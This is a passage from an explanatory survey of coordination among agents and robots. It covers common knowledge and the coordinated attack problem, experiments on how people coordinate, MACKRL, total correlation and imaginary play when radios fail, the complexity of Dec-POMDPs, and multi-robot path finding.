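How high *p* must be depends on the cost of acting alone. If success is worth 1, acting alone costs *L* and the safe action pays 0, *p* has to be at least *L*/(1 + *L*). Row can raise *p* by sending several copies of the message, if each has a separate 10 percent chance of getting lost:

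| Loss from acting alone | *p* needed | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.889 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.980 | 2 |
| 500 | 0.998 | 3 |

The agents can make coordination likely, but they cannot guarantee it. To make it likely, they need to know how often messages fail, and *A computer scientist looks at game theory* notes that this probability is often hard to characterize in the situations that the coordinated attack problem represents. If an enemy jams the radio, for example, all three copies of a message will fail together.

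A shared reward also lowers the threshold. Rubinstein's players each care about their own payoff, so a player who stays with A loses nothing when the other plays B alone. Suppose instead that two robots each want to maximize the sum of both payoffs. A robot that stays with A while its teammate plays B then counts the teammate's loss of 2 as its own, so B is the better choice whenever *p* is above 1/3. Since 1/3 is less than 9/19, the robots can coordinate even with the automatic answers. They could agree beforehand that Row plays B in the good game and Column plays B after receiving at least one message. If Row hears nothing back, B is worth −2/19 to the team and A is worth −18/19, so Row should keep to the agreement. The policy fails only when the first message is lost.

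### Is common knowledge attained, or needed?

Experimenters have found that people often do play B after a few messages, and Lederman argues that they are right to. He imagines the two generals explaining to their queen that seventeen messages had not been enough. In his analysis, the paradox consists of three claims that cannot all be true:

- Rational generals attack only if they commonly believe that they will.
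- Messages over a faulty channel cannot give them this common belief.
- Attacking after a few messages can be rational.

Lederman rejects the first claim. Its proof assumes common belief that the generals are rational, meaning that each attacks only if he believes the other will. If they believe this only to finitely many levels, the conclusion no longer follows. For example, two generals who have never met may each wonder whether the other is a fanatic who would attack regardless, or whether the other suspects *him* of being one.

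In the electronic mail game, such a suspicion can make it rational to play B. Suppose Column thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Row plays B whenever the game is good, even though this is not in Row's interest, and a 40 percent chance that Row plays B only after receiving an answer. After receiving one message and answering it, Column puts the chance that Row plays B at 0.6 + 0.4 × 9/19, or 15/19. Column's expected payoff from playing B is then 15/19 − 8/19 = 7/19, so Column can rationally choose it. After enough messages, a Row who expects to face such a Column can rationally play B too. Both players can be rational, as long as there is some doubt about rationality somewhere in their beliefs about each other's beliefs.

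In *Uncommon Knowledge* (2017), Lederman goes further and argues that people don't have common knowledge even of what they are looking at together, because perception is inexact. Suppose Ann and Ben are looking at a mast that looks 10 metres tall to Ann, and each knows only that it looks the same height to the other, to within 10 centimetres. Ann can't rule out that it looks 9.9 metres tall to Ben. If it did, Ben couldn't rule out that it looks 9.8 metres tall to Ann. After 81 such steps, the chain reaches a possibility in which the mast looks less than 2 metres tall to one of them. Aumann's test for common knowledge follows such chains, so by that test it is not common knowledge that the mast looks taller than 2 metres to both of them.

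The philosopher Richmond Thomason replies that this kind of objection is a form of scepticism, which needs a philosophical remedy, not a technical one. Halpern and Moses had already conceded much of the objection for computers, because a fact becomes common knowledge for every member of a group at the same instant, and practical systems cannot guarantee that anything happens simultaneously. They concluded that agents can still safely act as if they had common knowledge, provided they will never encounter anything that contradicts that assumption.

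Lederman's solution suits people better than robots. He accepts that generals with a common belief in each other's rationality could not coordinate in this way, but thinks that real people lack this belief. Robots that run identical programs may well have common knowledge of how they all make decisions, so they cannot rely on doubts about each other's rationality to coordinate. Their designer has to solve the problem in the program, by deciding for them how much risk to take.

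### Beliefs at the moment of acting

The generals need common knowledge because they have to attack at the same time. In *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* (2023), Friedenberg and Halpern show that agents who act at different times need less. This contradicts the theories of joint intentions and SharedPlans, which require mutual belief.

Their example also has two generals. General Y finds an enemy camp that she is too weak to attack, and has to move on. She knows that General Z, who does not know about the enemy, will arrive at noon the next day. The generals' training covers this situation, so she sets traps to block the enemy's retreat and leaves a soldier behind to tell Z about them. At 11:30 the next morning, Y receives a false report that the enemy has captured Z, and gives up hope. Z arrives at noon, hears about the traps and attacks. The enemy retreats into the traps and loses.

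The generals won together, but they never had common belief in what they were doing. Z didn't know there was an enemy until noon, and by then Y thought Z would never come. But each had the right beliefs when acting. When Y set the traps, she believed that Z would attack at noon in the belief that she had set them. When Z attacked, he believed that she had set them expecting this, and so on. Friedenberg and Halpern call this *time-stamped common belief*, because it concerns each agent's beliefs at a particular time, and that time can differ between agents.

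In a second version of the story, Y sets traps to the south of the enemy and later to the west, so she acts at more than one time. *Action-stamped common belief* handles this by considering what agents believe whenever they act for the group. A fact is action-stamped common belief if every member believes it whenever they act for the group, believes at those times that the others believe it whenever they act, and so on.

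Friedenberg and Halpern prove that action-stamped common belief is exactly what a team needs if each member acts only when they believe that everyone will do their part. They treat this restriction on when members act as part of what it means to act jointly. Two crooks who happen to rob the same bank on the same day, each disabling half of its alarms without knowing about the other, aren't acting jointly in this sense. If all the members have to act at the same time, action-stamped common belief becomes ordinary common belief, so the original coordinated attack problem remains just as hard.

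The difference could matter in a rescue. Suppose an earthquake has trapped people under a roof. Rescuers go in to secure the roof so that a robot can take it apart, although securing it will make it more dangerous for them to leave. They expect the robot in two to three hours, but it takes almost eight. For all the robot knows, the rescuers have given up on it, so there is no common belief in the plan. A robot that required common belief before acting would refuse to start, and everyone would have to wait a week for heavier machinery. But the robot knows that the rescuers finished their part while they still expected it, so it can safely do its own.

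This works because the rescuers' later doubts can't undo what they have done. If they had to hold up the roof until the robot came, the robot would need to know whether they were still there. In the generals' story, if Y's part had been to guard the road until noon, she could not have helped Z, because she would have left at 11:30. Z also needs to hear about the traps, and Friedenberg and Halpern assume that the soldier's message is reliable.

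The robots need only this weaker condition to share the passage, provided that the east robot can see the west robot come out. The west robot enters believing that the east robot will wait, and the east robot enters after seeing that the passage is free. Between those two entries, it doesn't matter what each robot believes about the other's beliefs.

### What people do with different levels of knowledge

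Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, tested whether people treat common knowledge differently from shared knowledge. They paired participants in an online game as a butcher and a baker. Each could work alone for a small, certain profit or try to work together, with the butcher making hot dogs and the baker making buns. Working together could pay more, but only if both chose it.

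Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative* describes four experiments, with over 1,000 participants in total, that varied what people knew about the benefits of working together. Some learned that working together would pay more, but not whether their partner knew this. Others also learned that their partner knew, and still others that their partner knew that they knew. In the last condition, a loudspeaker announced the information to everyone.

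FORRT's record of the study, in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat it, by Peters and colleagues in 2019. The table compares their results with the rounded figures that Thomas gave in an interview with Reuell (2015), in *How people use "common knowledge" to coordinate their actions*:

| What the participant knew | Chose to work together, original | Chose to work together, replication |
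|---|---|---|
| Working together pays more | about 15% | 39% |
| The partner knows this too | about 50% | 43% |
| The partner knows that the participant knows | about 50% | 55% |
| Common knowledge | about 85% | 70% |

Thomas and colleagues gave a single figure for both kinds of shared knowledge. The replication confirmed that more people try to coordinate as their knowledge increases, and the result was statistically significant. But the difference between the lowest and highest levels was 31 percentage points instead of about 70, and Peters and colleagues excluded 345 people and kept only 247. The large jump in the original figures suggests that people treat common knowledge as a separate category, as Thomas and colleagues had predicted. The steadier rise in the replication is also consistent with people simply becoming more confident with each level.

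People can also act as if they had common knowledge when they don't. In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) ran three experiments with 802 people, using a game in which players could reach several levels of shared knowledge but never common knowledge. Although a mismatch carried a heavy penalty, many players took the risky action after only a few levels, and were about as certain of it as if they had common knowledge.

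Nobody can think through an infinite chain of beliefs. To explain how people still recognize common knowledge, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, propose that people keep track of a few levels and otherwise rely on a sense that an event is public. In one of their two studies, 57 people watched cartoons in which two security guards, Sally and Edward, see a student spill coffee in a library. Participants judged whether Edward had reason to believe a sentence with 18 levels of "she knows that I know". When the guards had seen the spill in plain view of each other, 89.5 percent said he did. When each had seen it from behind a bookshelf, and Edward therefore had no reason to believe the sentence, 17.5 percent said he did.

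De Freitas and colleagues use "common knowledge" to include credible common belief, in Monderer and Samet's sense. This broader definition avoids part of Lederman's challenge, because people may coordinate well on a belief that is only very likely to be common. It also explains some coordination failures, since people sometimes treat an event as public when it isn't.

### Common knowledge from overlapping views

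Robots can use their sensors to work out what is public. *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning* (Schroeder de Witt, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) builds a training method, MACKRL, around this idea. In *reinforcement learning*, a program improves its policy by trial and error, guided by rewards. MACKRL trains the agents together on their pooled observations, but afterwards each agent must act on its own observations, without messages.

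Suppose two robots are 3 metres apart, each sees everything within 5 metres, and this range is common knowledge. Each sees the other, so each can work out which part of the floor they both see, and whatever is there is common knowledge between them. A third robot that sees both of them but is out of their sight shares no common knowledge with them. Under some assumptions, a group's common knowledge consists of the objects that all its members see, provided all the members can see each other.

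A pair of robots can then follow a joint policy that depends only on these objects. Each feeds the same information into the same policy, gets the same joint action and carries out its own part. They don't need to be ranked, as they do in the lexicographic convention, because training has already settled which joint action the policy picks. During training, the policy also has to try random actions, so the agents start their random number generators from the same *seed*, a number that determines the whole sequence, to make sure they all make the same "random" choice. After training, they always take the action the policy rates highest and no longer need the seed.

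Relying only on common knowledge has a cost, because an agent has to ignore everything that it alone can see. MACKRL deals with this through three levels of controllers:

1. A pair selector divides the team into pairs, using what is common knowledge to the whole team.
2. A controller for each pair uses what is common knowledge to the two agents. It either chooses a joint action for them or leaves each to decide alone.
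3. If it leaves the decision to them, each agent's own controller chooses an action from everything that the agent has observed.

Every agent can compute its branch of this hierarchy by itself. But the number of possible pairings grows quickly, reaching 10,395 for 11 agents. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that the agents learned only somewhat more slowly when the selector chose from a small random sample of pairings.

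The first test of MACKRL was a two-agent game in which a coin toss selects one of two payoff tables. Each agent has a 75 percent chance of seeing which table is in play. Sometimes both see it and this is common knowledge, and sometimes each sees it or misses it independently. With no common knowledge, MACKRL did as well as agents that learned separately, and when everything the agents saw was common knowledge, it did as well as a central controller. In between, it did better than separate agents and agents that used only common knowledge, but worse than a central controller that saw what both agents saw.

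Noisy sensors prevent true common knowledge, even if everyone knows how noisy they are. Each agent has only its own estimate of what is common knowledge, so two agents may compute different probabilities for the same joint action. They will disagree less often if they use a shared random number to choose. Suppose one robot's policy gives the west-first order a probability of 0.7 and the other's gives it 0.6. If they draw separate random numbers, they will choose different orders 46 percent of the time. If both use the same number between 0 and 1, and choose west-first when it is below their own probability, they will differ only when it falls between 0.6 and 0.7, which happens 10 percent of the time.

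To test this, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues randomly corrupted the signal that told each agent whether the table was common knowledge. The agents' performance declined gradually. This fits the analysis of common *p*-belief, since a small chance of a mismatch matters little when a mismatch does little harm. The result doesn't show that the method is safe when a mismatch would make two robots collide.

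They then applied MACKRL to battles in the video game StarCraft II, where each unit sees only its surroundings. Teams of three marines, eight marines, or a mixed group of five units fought an equal force controlled by the game. On all three maps, MACKRL learned faster and ended up better than Central-V, which trains in nearly the same way but doesn't use common knowledge. It also learned faster than COMA and QMIX, two leading methods of the time, though QMIX eventually reached a similar level. The comparison with Central-V is the most informative because the two methods shared their settings wherever possible. The trained pair controllers almost always chose a joint action when the agents had a lot of common knowledge.

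Later researchers treated MACKRL as one member of a larger family. *F2A2* (2020) restated it within a general framework for training cooperative agents, and Sokota's *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (2020) traced the use of common knowledge through several research communities. If agents base their decisions on common knowledge, a planner can treat the whole team as a single agent, as Boutilier did for agents who all see the full state. But the planner must choose in advance what each agent will do for every private observation it might have, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Sokota's method uses neural networks to approximate this calculation. It found an optimal joint policy in most runs on two test games. These games had up to tens of thousands of states and were far larger than any that earlier researchers had solved exactly.

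## What changes when actions can fail

Two robots that share a plan can each work out what the other will try to do. To know where the other is, they also need to know whether each attempt worked. This depends on whether actions have deterministic or stochastic effects, and on whether the whole team sees the results. If all the agents know the starting position and follow the same plan or policy, there are four cases:

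| | The whole team sees each result | Only the acting agent sees its result |
|---|---|---|
| **Deterministic effects** | No messages needed | No messages needed, because each agent can calculate the results it can't see |
| **Stochastic effects** | No messages needed, because the joint policy continues from the new state | The agents' pictures of the situation diverge, so they need messages, spare time or a policy that makes them depend less on each other |

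When actions have deterministic effects, it does no harm if each robot sees only the results of its own actions, because the robots can keep track of each other by counting steps, even around a bend in the passage.

Random outcomes don't disrupt coordination either if every agent sees them, as in Boutilier's model. Roth (2007) explains that agents can then predict each other's actions because each can identify the state by itself and the joint policy assigns one joint action to that state. If the west robot slips and both robots see it, they look up the same new state in the same policy, so they lose a step but still agree on what to do next.

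A problem arises when the west robot slips beyond the bend. It knows it has fallen behind, but the east robot still counts steps and expects it to come out on time.

### Waiting instead of asking

The east robot can allow for slips by waiting longer. Suppose the west robot needs three successful moves to get through the passage, and each attempt fails with probability 0.05. If the east robot waits three steps, the west robot is out only if it hasn't slipped at all, which has a probability of 0.95³, or 0.857. Waiting four steps allows for one slip, and waiting five allows for two:

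| Steps the east robot waits | Probability that the west robot is still inside |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.143 |
| 4 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 0.001 |

Waiting can therefore replace a message, but it adds delay and doesn't rule out collisions. With a radio, the west robot could report as soon as it was out, after 3.16 steps on average. An east robot that always waits five steps loses almost two steps per crossing and still collides about once in a thousand crossings. If each step of delay counts as a loss of 1 unit, waiting a fourth step is worthwhile only if a collision counts as a loss of more than about 8 units. That threshold rises to about 78 units for a fifth step and 930 for a sixth.

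Longer passages need more spare time. If the west robot needs 20 successful moves, the east robot has to wait 25 steps to bring the risk down to about 0.001.

These numbers assume that slips are independent and that the robots know how often slips happen. If the west robot's wheel also jams permanently in one out of a hundred crossings, the risk stays above 0.01 however long the east robot waits.

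### Imaginary teammates

A team may also lose a radio it expected to have. *Planning Not to Talk* (Karabag, Neary and Topcu, 2022) studies what such a team should do. In its example, two robots have to reach their targets through either of two narrow valleys while keeping a minimum distance from each other. The bottom route is shorter for both. The top route runs beside a lake, and the team fails if either robot falls in. Each robot sees only its own location, and its movements don't affect whether the other slips.

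While the radio works, the robots report their locations at every step, choose a joint action from the joint policy, and each carry out their own part. When it fails, they switch to *imaginary play*:

1. Each robot imagines its teammate at the last position it knows of, or at the starting position if the radio never worked, and simulates any move the teammate has made since.
2. It applies the joint policy to its own real position and its teammate's imagined position, which gives it a joint action.
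3. It carries out its own part of this joint action and simulates its teammate's part, including the chance of a slip.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the radio works again, and then replaces the imagined position with the real one.

The starting position has to be common knowledge, as the proofs in *Planning Not to Talk* assume. Otherwise, robots that never communicated would start out imagining their teammates in the wrong positions.

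An imaginary teammate slips as often as the real one, but at different moments. Suppose the policy is for the east robot to enter the passage when the west robot comes out. Without a radio, the east robot enters when the imaginary west robot comes out. The robots collide whenever the imaginary crossing is faster than the real one, which happens about 12 percent of the time. This is hardly better than waiting three steps, and much worse than waiting four. The robots would do better with a policy designed to work without communication.

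### Total correlation

To find such policies, Karabag and colleagues measure how strongly the agents' behaviour depends on one another's under a given policy. Their measure uses *entropy*, written *H*, which is the amount of uncertainty in a random quantity. If a robot's possible paths have probabilities *p*, the entropy of its path is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all the paths. The entropy is 0 if the robot always takes the same path, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if it chooses between two equally likely paths.

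The *total correlation* of a policy is the sum of the entropies of the agents' separate paths, minus the entropy of all their paths taken together. For two robots with paths X₁ and X₂,

C = H(X₁) + H(X₂) − H(X₁, X₂)

If the robots behave independently, the entropies add up and C is 0. It rises above 0 for two reasons:

- **Random choices that have to match.** Suppose the robots never slip, and toss a single coin to decide who crosses first. Each path has an entropy of 0.69, but so does the pair, because one coin settles both paths. C is therefore 0.69.
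- **Reactions to a teammate's state.** Suppose the west robot always goes first but may slip, and the east robot enters as soon as it comes out. The east robot's entry time then depends entirely on the west robot's slips. C equals the entropy of the west robot's crossing time, which is 0.46 with the numbers above.

C also measures how much the team's behaviour changes when it loses its radio. In imaginary play, each robot by itself takes each path exactly as often as it would with a radio, but its path no longer depends on its teammate's. Karabag and colleagues show that C equals the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the team's paths with messages and its paths in imaginary play. This limits how far the probability of success can fall:

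success without messages ≥ success with messages − √(1 − e^(−C))

Applied to the passage, the formula gives these guarantees:

| Policy | C | Success with messages | Guaranteed without | Actual without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coin decides who goes first, and the other robot waits until the first is out | 1.15 | 1 | 0.17 | about 0.44 |
| The west robot goes first, and the east robot waits until it is out | 0.46 | 1 | 0.39 | about 0.88 |
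| The west robot goes first, and the east robot waits five steps | 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The last policy performs slightly worse than the others when the radio works, because it ignores information the robots could get by radio. However, its performance doesn't drop when the radio fails.

The guarantee holds however the radio fails, even if failures depend on where the robots are, as when a mountain blocks the signal. Intermittent contact can't raise the divergence above C. If messages fail independently at each step with probability *q*, *q*C replaces C in the formula. For a policy with a C of 2.44 that succeeds 97 percent of the time with messages, the guaranteed success rate is 92 percent if one step in a thousand has no contact, and 81 percent if one in a hundred has none. Karabag and colleagues also give a bound that depends on the number of steps in the task instead of C, since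 a short task may end before any message fails.

### Choosing separate valleys

Karabag and colleagues then looked for joint policies that succeed often, finish quickly and keep the agents as independent as possible. Their program maximizes

success with messages − 0.01 × expected number of steps − 0.4 × C

The program replaces C with an upper limit that is easier to calculate. It finds a policy that no small change can improve, though it may not be the best overall. The baseline for comparison was a policy chosen to maximize success on the assumption that the radio always works. In both cases, each action fails with probability 0.05 and moves the robot to another neighbouring cell.

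| Policy | C | Success with messages | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 13.8 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Minimum dependency | 2.44 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The baseline robots take turns using the bottom valley, so they have to report their positions at every step. The minimum-dependency robots use different valleys, so neither needs to know where the other is, but one has to pass the lake, which helps explain their slightly lower success rate. When messages failed at random, the baseline's success rate fell markedly once more than about 40 percent of steps had no contact, while the minimum-dependency policy's success rate stayed the same.

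The bound explains very little of this. At a C of 2.44, the square root is 0.955, so the formula guarantees a success rate of only about 0.015, while the actual rate was 0.97. It guarantees nothing for the baseline. To guarantee a loss of at most five percentage points, C would have to be no more than 0.0025. The bound is so loose because total correlation includes every dependence, even harmless ones. For example, two robots on different floors that stop to recharge at the same random times have a high total correlation but can't collide. Reducing C is still a useful way to search for policies, but the team has to test the policies it finds.

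The computation the method needs also grows quickly with the number of robots. The two-robot problem has 15,625 variables, one for each combination of positions and actions, and a third robot on the same map would raise this to almost two million.

Independence is also useful when messages arrive but are unreliable. In *Differential Privacy in Cooperative Multiagent Planning* (2023), robots randomly alter what they report to keep their exact movements private. In a two-robot navigation task, the baseline's success rate fell from 0.99 to 0.13 when the robots used these altered reports. The researchers again minimized total correlation, and the lower it was, the more often the team succeeded.

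Total correlation is less suitable when some of the agents can still talk. In *Synthesis of Communication Policies for Multi-Agent Systems Robust to Communication Restrictions*, Soudijani and Dimitrova (2025) consider three robots, where only two can exchange their exact positions at a time. Two of the robots can each choose between a target at the top of the map and one at the bottom. If both go to the top, they have to talk to each other, but the third robot can ignore them. If both go to the bottom, all three have to talk at once, which the limit forbids. Minimizing total correlation would also penalize the dependence between the two robots that are allowed to talk. Soudijani and Dimitrova instead penalize only the information the robots would need beyond the limit. Their planner also chooses which robots should talk at each step, based on facts that all the robots know, such as which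 region each one is in. Any robot left out uses imaginary play instead.

### What a shared seed can fix

The trained agents in MACKRL made matching random choices by giving their random number generators the same seed. A shared seed also removes the part of total correlation that comes from random choices. If the robots at the passage share a seed, both know without a message how the coin landed, and C falls from 1.15 to 0.46. Their success without messages rises from about 0.44 to 0.88.

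The remaining 0.46 comes from slips. These depend on dust on the floor, not on the robots' random number generators, so the robots can't predict them from a seed. The east robot needs a message, a sensor or spare time to deal with them.

Agents often need very little shared randomness to coordinate. In an example from *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026), two agents must choose opposite actions, and the two possible assignments must be equally likely. They can do this with one shared random bit, but not with independent random choices. With log₂ *K* shared bits, rounded up, agents can jointly choose among *K* patterns of behaviour and act independently within the chosen pattern. For example, 10 bits cover 1,024 patterns.

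The gain from a shared source of randomness can grow without limit as the penalty for a mismatch, *R*, increases. Bernstein, Amato and colleagues show this in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2009) with two agents who have no memory and can't tell which of two states they are in. If the agents randomize separately, the best they can do in every state is to lose *R*/2 per step on average, and they do better with the shared source.

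*Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026) separates the two problems mathematically for agents that learn to imitate an expert planner. Even if each agent perfectly learns how the expert chooses that agent's action, the agents' combined actions may not match the expert's, because each agent draws its action separately at random. This error is at least as large as the total correlation among the expert's actions given the full situation. When this total correlation is zero, the agents may still fail to match the expert if some of them lack information that the expert used. Messages reduce this second error by giving each agent more information about the situation.

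### Why planning for private outcomes is hard

It would be better to find the best policy without communication directly than to adapt one that assumes agents can communicate. The standard model for this is the *decentralized partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP, which adds private observations to Boutilier's model. After each joint action, every agent receives an observation with a probability that depends on the action and the new state. An agent can't choose an action by looking up the state, so its policy has to specify an action for every sequence of observations it might receive.

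The number of possible policies grows extremely fast with the number of steps. Suppose two agents each have two actions and receive one of two observations after each step. Over four steps, an agent can face 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 situations, so it has 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible policies. The two agents together have over a billion possible pairs of policies. With a fifth step, they have more than four billion billion.

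Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this growth comes from the problem itself. Even with two agents and a limited number of steps, deciding whether some policy reaches a given reward is *NEXP-complete*. Researchers have proved that no fast general method exists for NEXP-complete problems, whereas they only believe this about NP-complete problems, such as finding a useful social law. The time needed to solve a NEXP-complete problem is probably doubly exponential in the worst case.

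The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. The puzzle is to cover a huge square grid with tiles of a few types, where only certain types may be next to each other and the top left corner must have a particular type. The task works as follows:

1. Chance picks two positions on the grid, one binary digit at a time. Agent 1 sees only the digits of the first position, and agent 2 sees only those of the second.
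2. Each agent names a tile type for the position it has seen.
3. If the positions are the same, the agents must name the same type. If they are neighbours, the two types must be allowed next to each other. An agent that has been given the corner must name the right type for it. The team loses 1 if it breaks any of these rules.

An agent doesn't know which position its teammate has seen, so its answer has to fit every possibility. The agents can be sure of losing nothing only if they have agreed on a correct tiling of the entire grid. On a grid of 1,024 by 1,024, it takes only 40 random bits to pick the two positions, but the agents' policies have to cover more than a million squares. If the agents could tell each other their positions, they would need only two tiles that fit together.

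Roth sets out how much difference messages make, using results by Pynadath and Tambe. In this table, P stands for problems that a computer can solve in reasonable time, and PSPACE is the class that also contains path finding with private destinations:

| What the agents observe | No messages | Messages at a cost | Free messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the full state | P | P | P |
| The agents see the full state only if they combine their observations | NEXP | NEXP | P |
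| Even their combined observations leave some of the state hidden | NEXP | NEXP | PSPACE |

The top row shows why planning is manageable when everyone sees each result. Allowing messages that carry a penalty doesn't make the problems in the other rows easier in the worst case, because the team must also plan which messages are worth sending.

A single agent that can't see the state can summarize everything it has observed in a *belief state*, which gives a probability for each possible state. Teammates with private observations have different beliefs, so they have no common belief state to plan from. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump in complexity from PSPACE to NEXP to this lack. Messages that make all observations public give the team a common belief state.

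Some teams have an easier problem. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004) classifies tasks by properties such as whether the agents affect one another's movements and whether they only need to reach a goal. The classes range in difficulty from P to NEXP, and the paper gives fast algorithms for two useful classes of goal-directed tasks. But even when the agents' movements are independent, as they are for the robots in the valleys, finding the best policy without messages is still NP-complete in general.

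### When only the start is uncertain

The top row of the two-by-two table relied on a known starting state. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where the starting state is unknown. In its model, actions and observations are deterministic, so only the starting state is uncertain.

This makes planning much easier for a single agent, because each observation can only rule out possible states. Planning for a team remains difficult, because each agent still has to consider everything its teammates might have seen, and the number of combinations of the agents' histories still grows exponentially.

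In one test problem, robots cross a map on which some roads may be blocked. A robot finds out whether a road is open only when it reaches one end of it, and the robots don't share this information. But they can see each other, so if one stops or circles near a road, its teammate can infer that the road is probably blocked.

You et al. plan for one robot at a time. They hold the other robots' policies fixed, find the best response to them, and then move on to the next robot until no robot can improve by changing its policy alone. With deterministic effects, each of these smaller problems is a deterministic single-agent problem, which existing programs can solve efficiently. The result may not be optimal, because the team might still do better if two robots changed their policies together.

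On the largest map, with 14 uncertain roads and over ten million states, the method earned an average reward of 873 in 28 minutes. The best earlier planner that could handle the problem earned 531 in 69 minutes. On the smallest map, another earlier planner did slightly better, earning 918 against 913, but took 13 times as long. A program designed to find optimal policies ran out of memory on the smallest map even when it planned only ten steps ahead. The method's developers, You and colleagues, warn that it isn't suitable when actions or observations are random.

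### Planning on what everyone knows

Agents with private observations usually have some information in common, such as earlier reports or the team's past actions. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) uses this information to turn the team's problem into one for a single decision-maker.

They imagine a *coordinator* that knows only what all the agents know. The right action may depend on an agent's private observation, which the coordinator can't see, so the coordinator gives each agent a *prescription*, a rule that assigns an action to each private observation the agent might have. For example, the rule might be "enter if your sensor shows the passage is clear, and otherwise wait".

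The prescriptions depend only on common information, so each agent can work them all out and apply its own, without a real coordinator. Nayyar and colleagues prove that the team can do as well this way as with any other policy.

Suppose two robots can both see whether a lamp is on. Each also has a private sensor with two possible readings and has to choose between two actions. A complete policy for one robot covers four combinations of lamp and sensor, so each robot has 2⁴ = 16 policies and the pair has 256. The coordinator can treat the two states of the lamp separately. In each state, a robot has only 2² = 4 prescriptions, so there are 16 pairs to compare, or 32 across both states instead of 256.

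In tasks with many steps, the coordinator keeps a belief about the state of the world and what each agent privately knows. After each step, it updates this belief using what the agents have just shared. This gives the team the common belief state it lacked, so programs for a single agent with partial information can solve the coordinator's problem.

The theory covers agents that share everything after a delay, share everything at regular intervals, or see each other's actions but not observations. It also covers agents that share nothing, but then it helps little, because the prescriptions have to cover each agent's whole private history. After ten steps with a two-valued sensor, an agent has 1,024 possible histories, and the coordinator has to choose among 2¹⁰²⁴ prescriptions for it. Reporting at regular intervals keeps these private histories short.

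If the planning involves random sampling, the agents again need to share a random number generator, as in *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2019).

### Speaking only when beliefs diverge

An agent can also use common information to decide when to communicate. In *Reasoning About Joint Beliefs for Execution-Time Communication Decisions* (Roth, Simmons and Veloso, 2005), each agent tracks every belief the team might hold if it pooled its observations, along with the probability of each. The agents choose a joint action that does well on average over these possibilities.

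When choosing a joint action, each agent ignores any observations it hasn't shared, so all the agents compute the same joint action and never make conflicting moves. An agent uses its private observations only to decide whether to share them. It works out what the team would do if it shared them, and does so if the improvement outweighs the penalty for sending a message. STEAM makes the same trade-off using rough ratings, but here the agent calculates it from a model of the task.

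Roth's thesis tests the method on a standard puzzle in which two agents face two doors, one hiding a tiger. They can listen for the tiger but may mishear, and they should open the same door together. Agents using the method sent 82.3 percent fewer messages and reported 48.7 percent fewer observations than agents that shared everything, but they earned only 74.4 percent of the reward because they acted more cautiously. In a different task, agents that chose which observations to report cut communication by a further 46.3 percent without a significant loss.

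The number of possible joint beliefs grows roughly exponentially between messages, so Roth's program keeps only a random sample of them. A small sample is quick to update but inaccurate.

Acting only on shared information can also lead a team to agree on the wrong action. *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman, 2025) gives an example in which two agents are looking for a fire. One has checked cell A and the other cell B. Both cells are almost certainly empty, but neither agent has reported this. Each is unsure only about the other's cell and a third cell, C. If each plans from what it knows, both choose the joint action of swapping cells. Their actions don't conflict, but each agent checks a cell the other has just checked. With their information combined, they would both have gone to C.

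Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman therefore have each agent consider what its teammate might have seen. The agent calculates how likely each joint action is to be the best one given everything the two know between them. If the probability of the most likely one is above a threshold, the agent selects it, and otherwise it communicates. It also checks how likely its teammate is to select the same joint action. The designer sets the threshold, and lowering it means fewer messages but more risk.

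They assume that messages arrive instantly and without errors. This matters because a team that speaks only when something is wrong takes silence to mean that all is well. Suppose the east robot at the passage enters after three steps unless the west robot reports that it is still inside. After each report, the east robot waits another step. The west robot then needs to send a report in only 14 percent of crossings. But if one message in ten gets lost, the robots collide in about 1.6 percent of crossings, slightly more often than if the east robot had no radio and always waited four steps. If the west robot instead reports when it has left the passage, and the east robot waits for that report, every crossing needs a message, but a lost message causes only a delay.

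## Path finding when robots run late

A robot that reports whenever it leaves a passage can share it safely, but a warehouse has many robots and many places where their paths cross. A central planner usually computes a complete joint plan for such fleets before any robot moves. Planners that accept a solution short of the best one can handle thousands of agents, according to Vyaltsev, Sagirova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding*.

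These plans usually assume that all the robots move in step, one cell at a time. Hönig, Kiesel and colleagues explain in *Persistent and Robust Execution of MAPF Schedules in Warehouses* (2018) that real robots don't move this way. A robot covers three metres faster in a single run than if it stops after each metre, and it may have to slow down for reasons the planner could not foresee.

### One late robot

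Hönig, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-Agent Path Finding with Kinematic Constraints*, give a small example. Cells A to E form a corridor one robot wide, and cell F is an alcove next to C. Robot 1 starts in A and has to reach E. Robot 2 starts in B and has to reach D. Robot 1 needs to overtake, so robot 2 steps into the alcove to let it by. The quickest plan takes four steps:

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
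|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | A | B | C | D | E |
| Robot 2 | B | C | F | C | D |

The plan works if both robots stay on schedule. But if robot 2 is slow to leave B, robot 1 runs into it during the first step.

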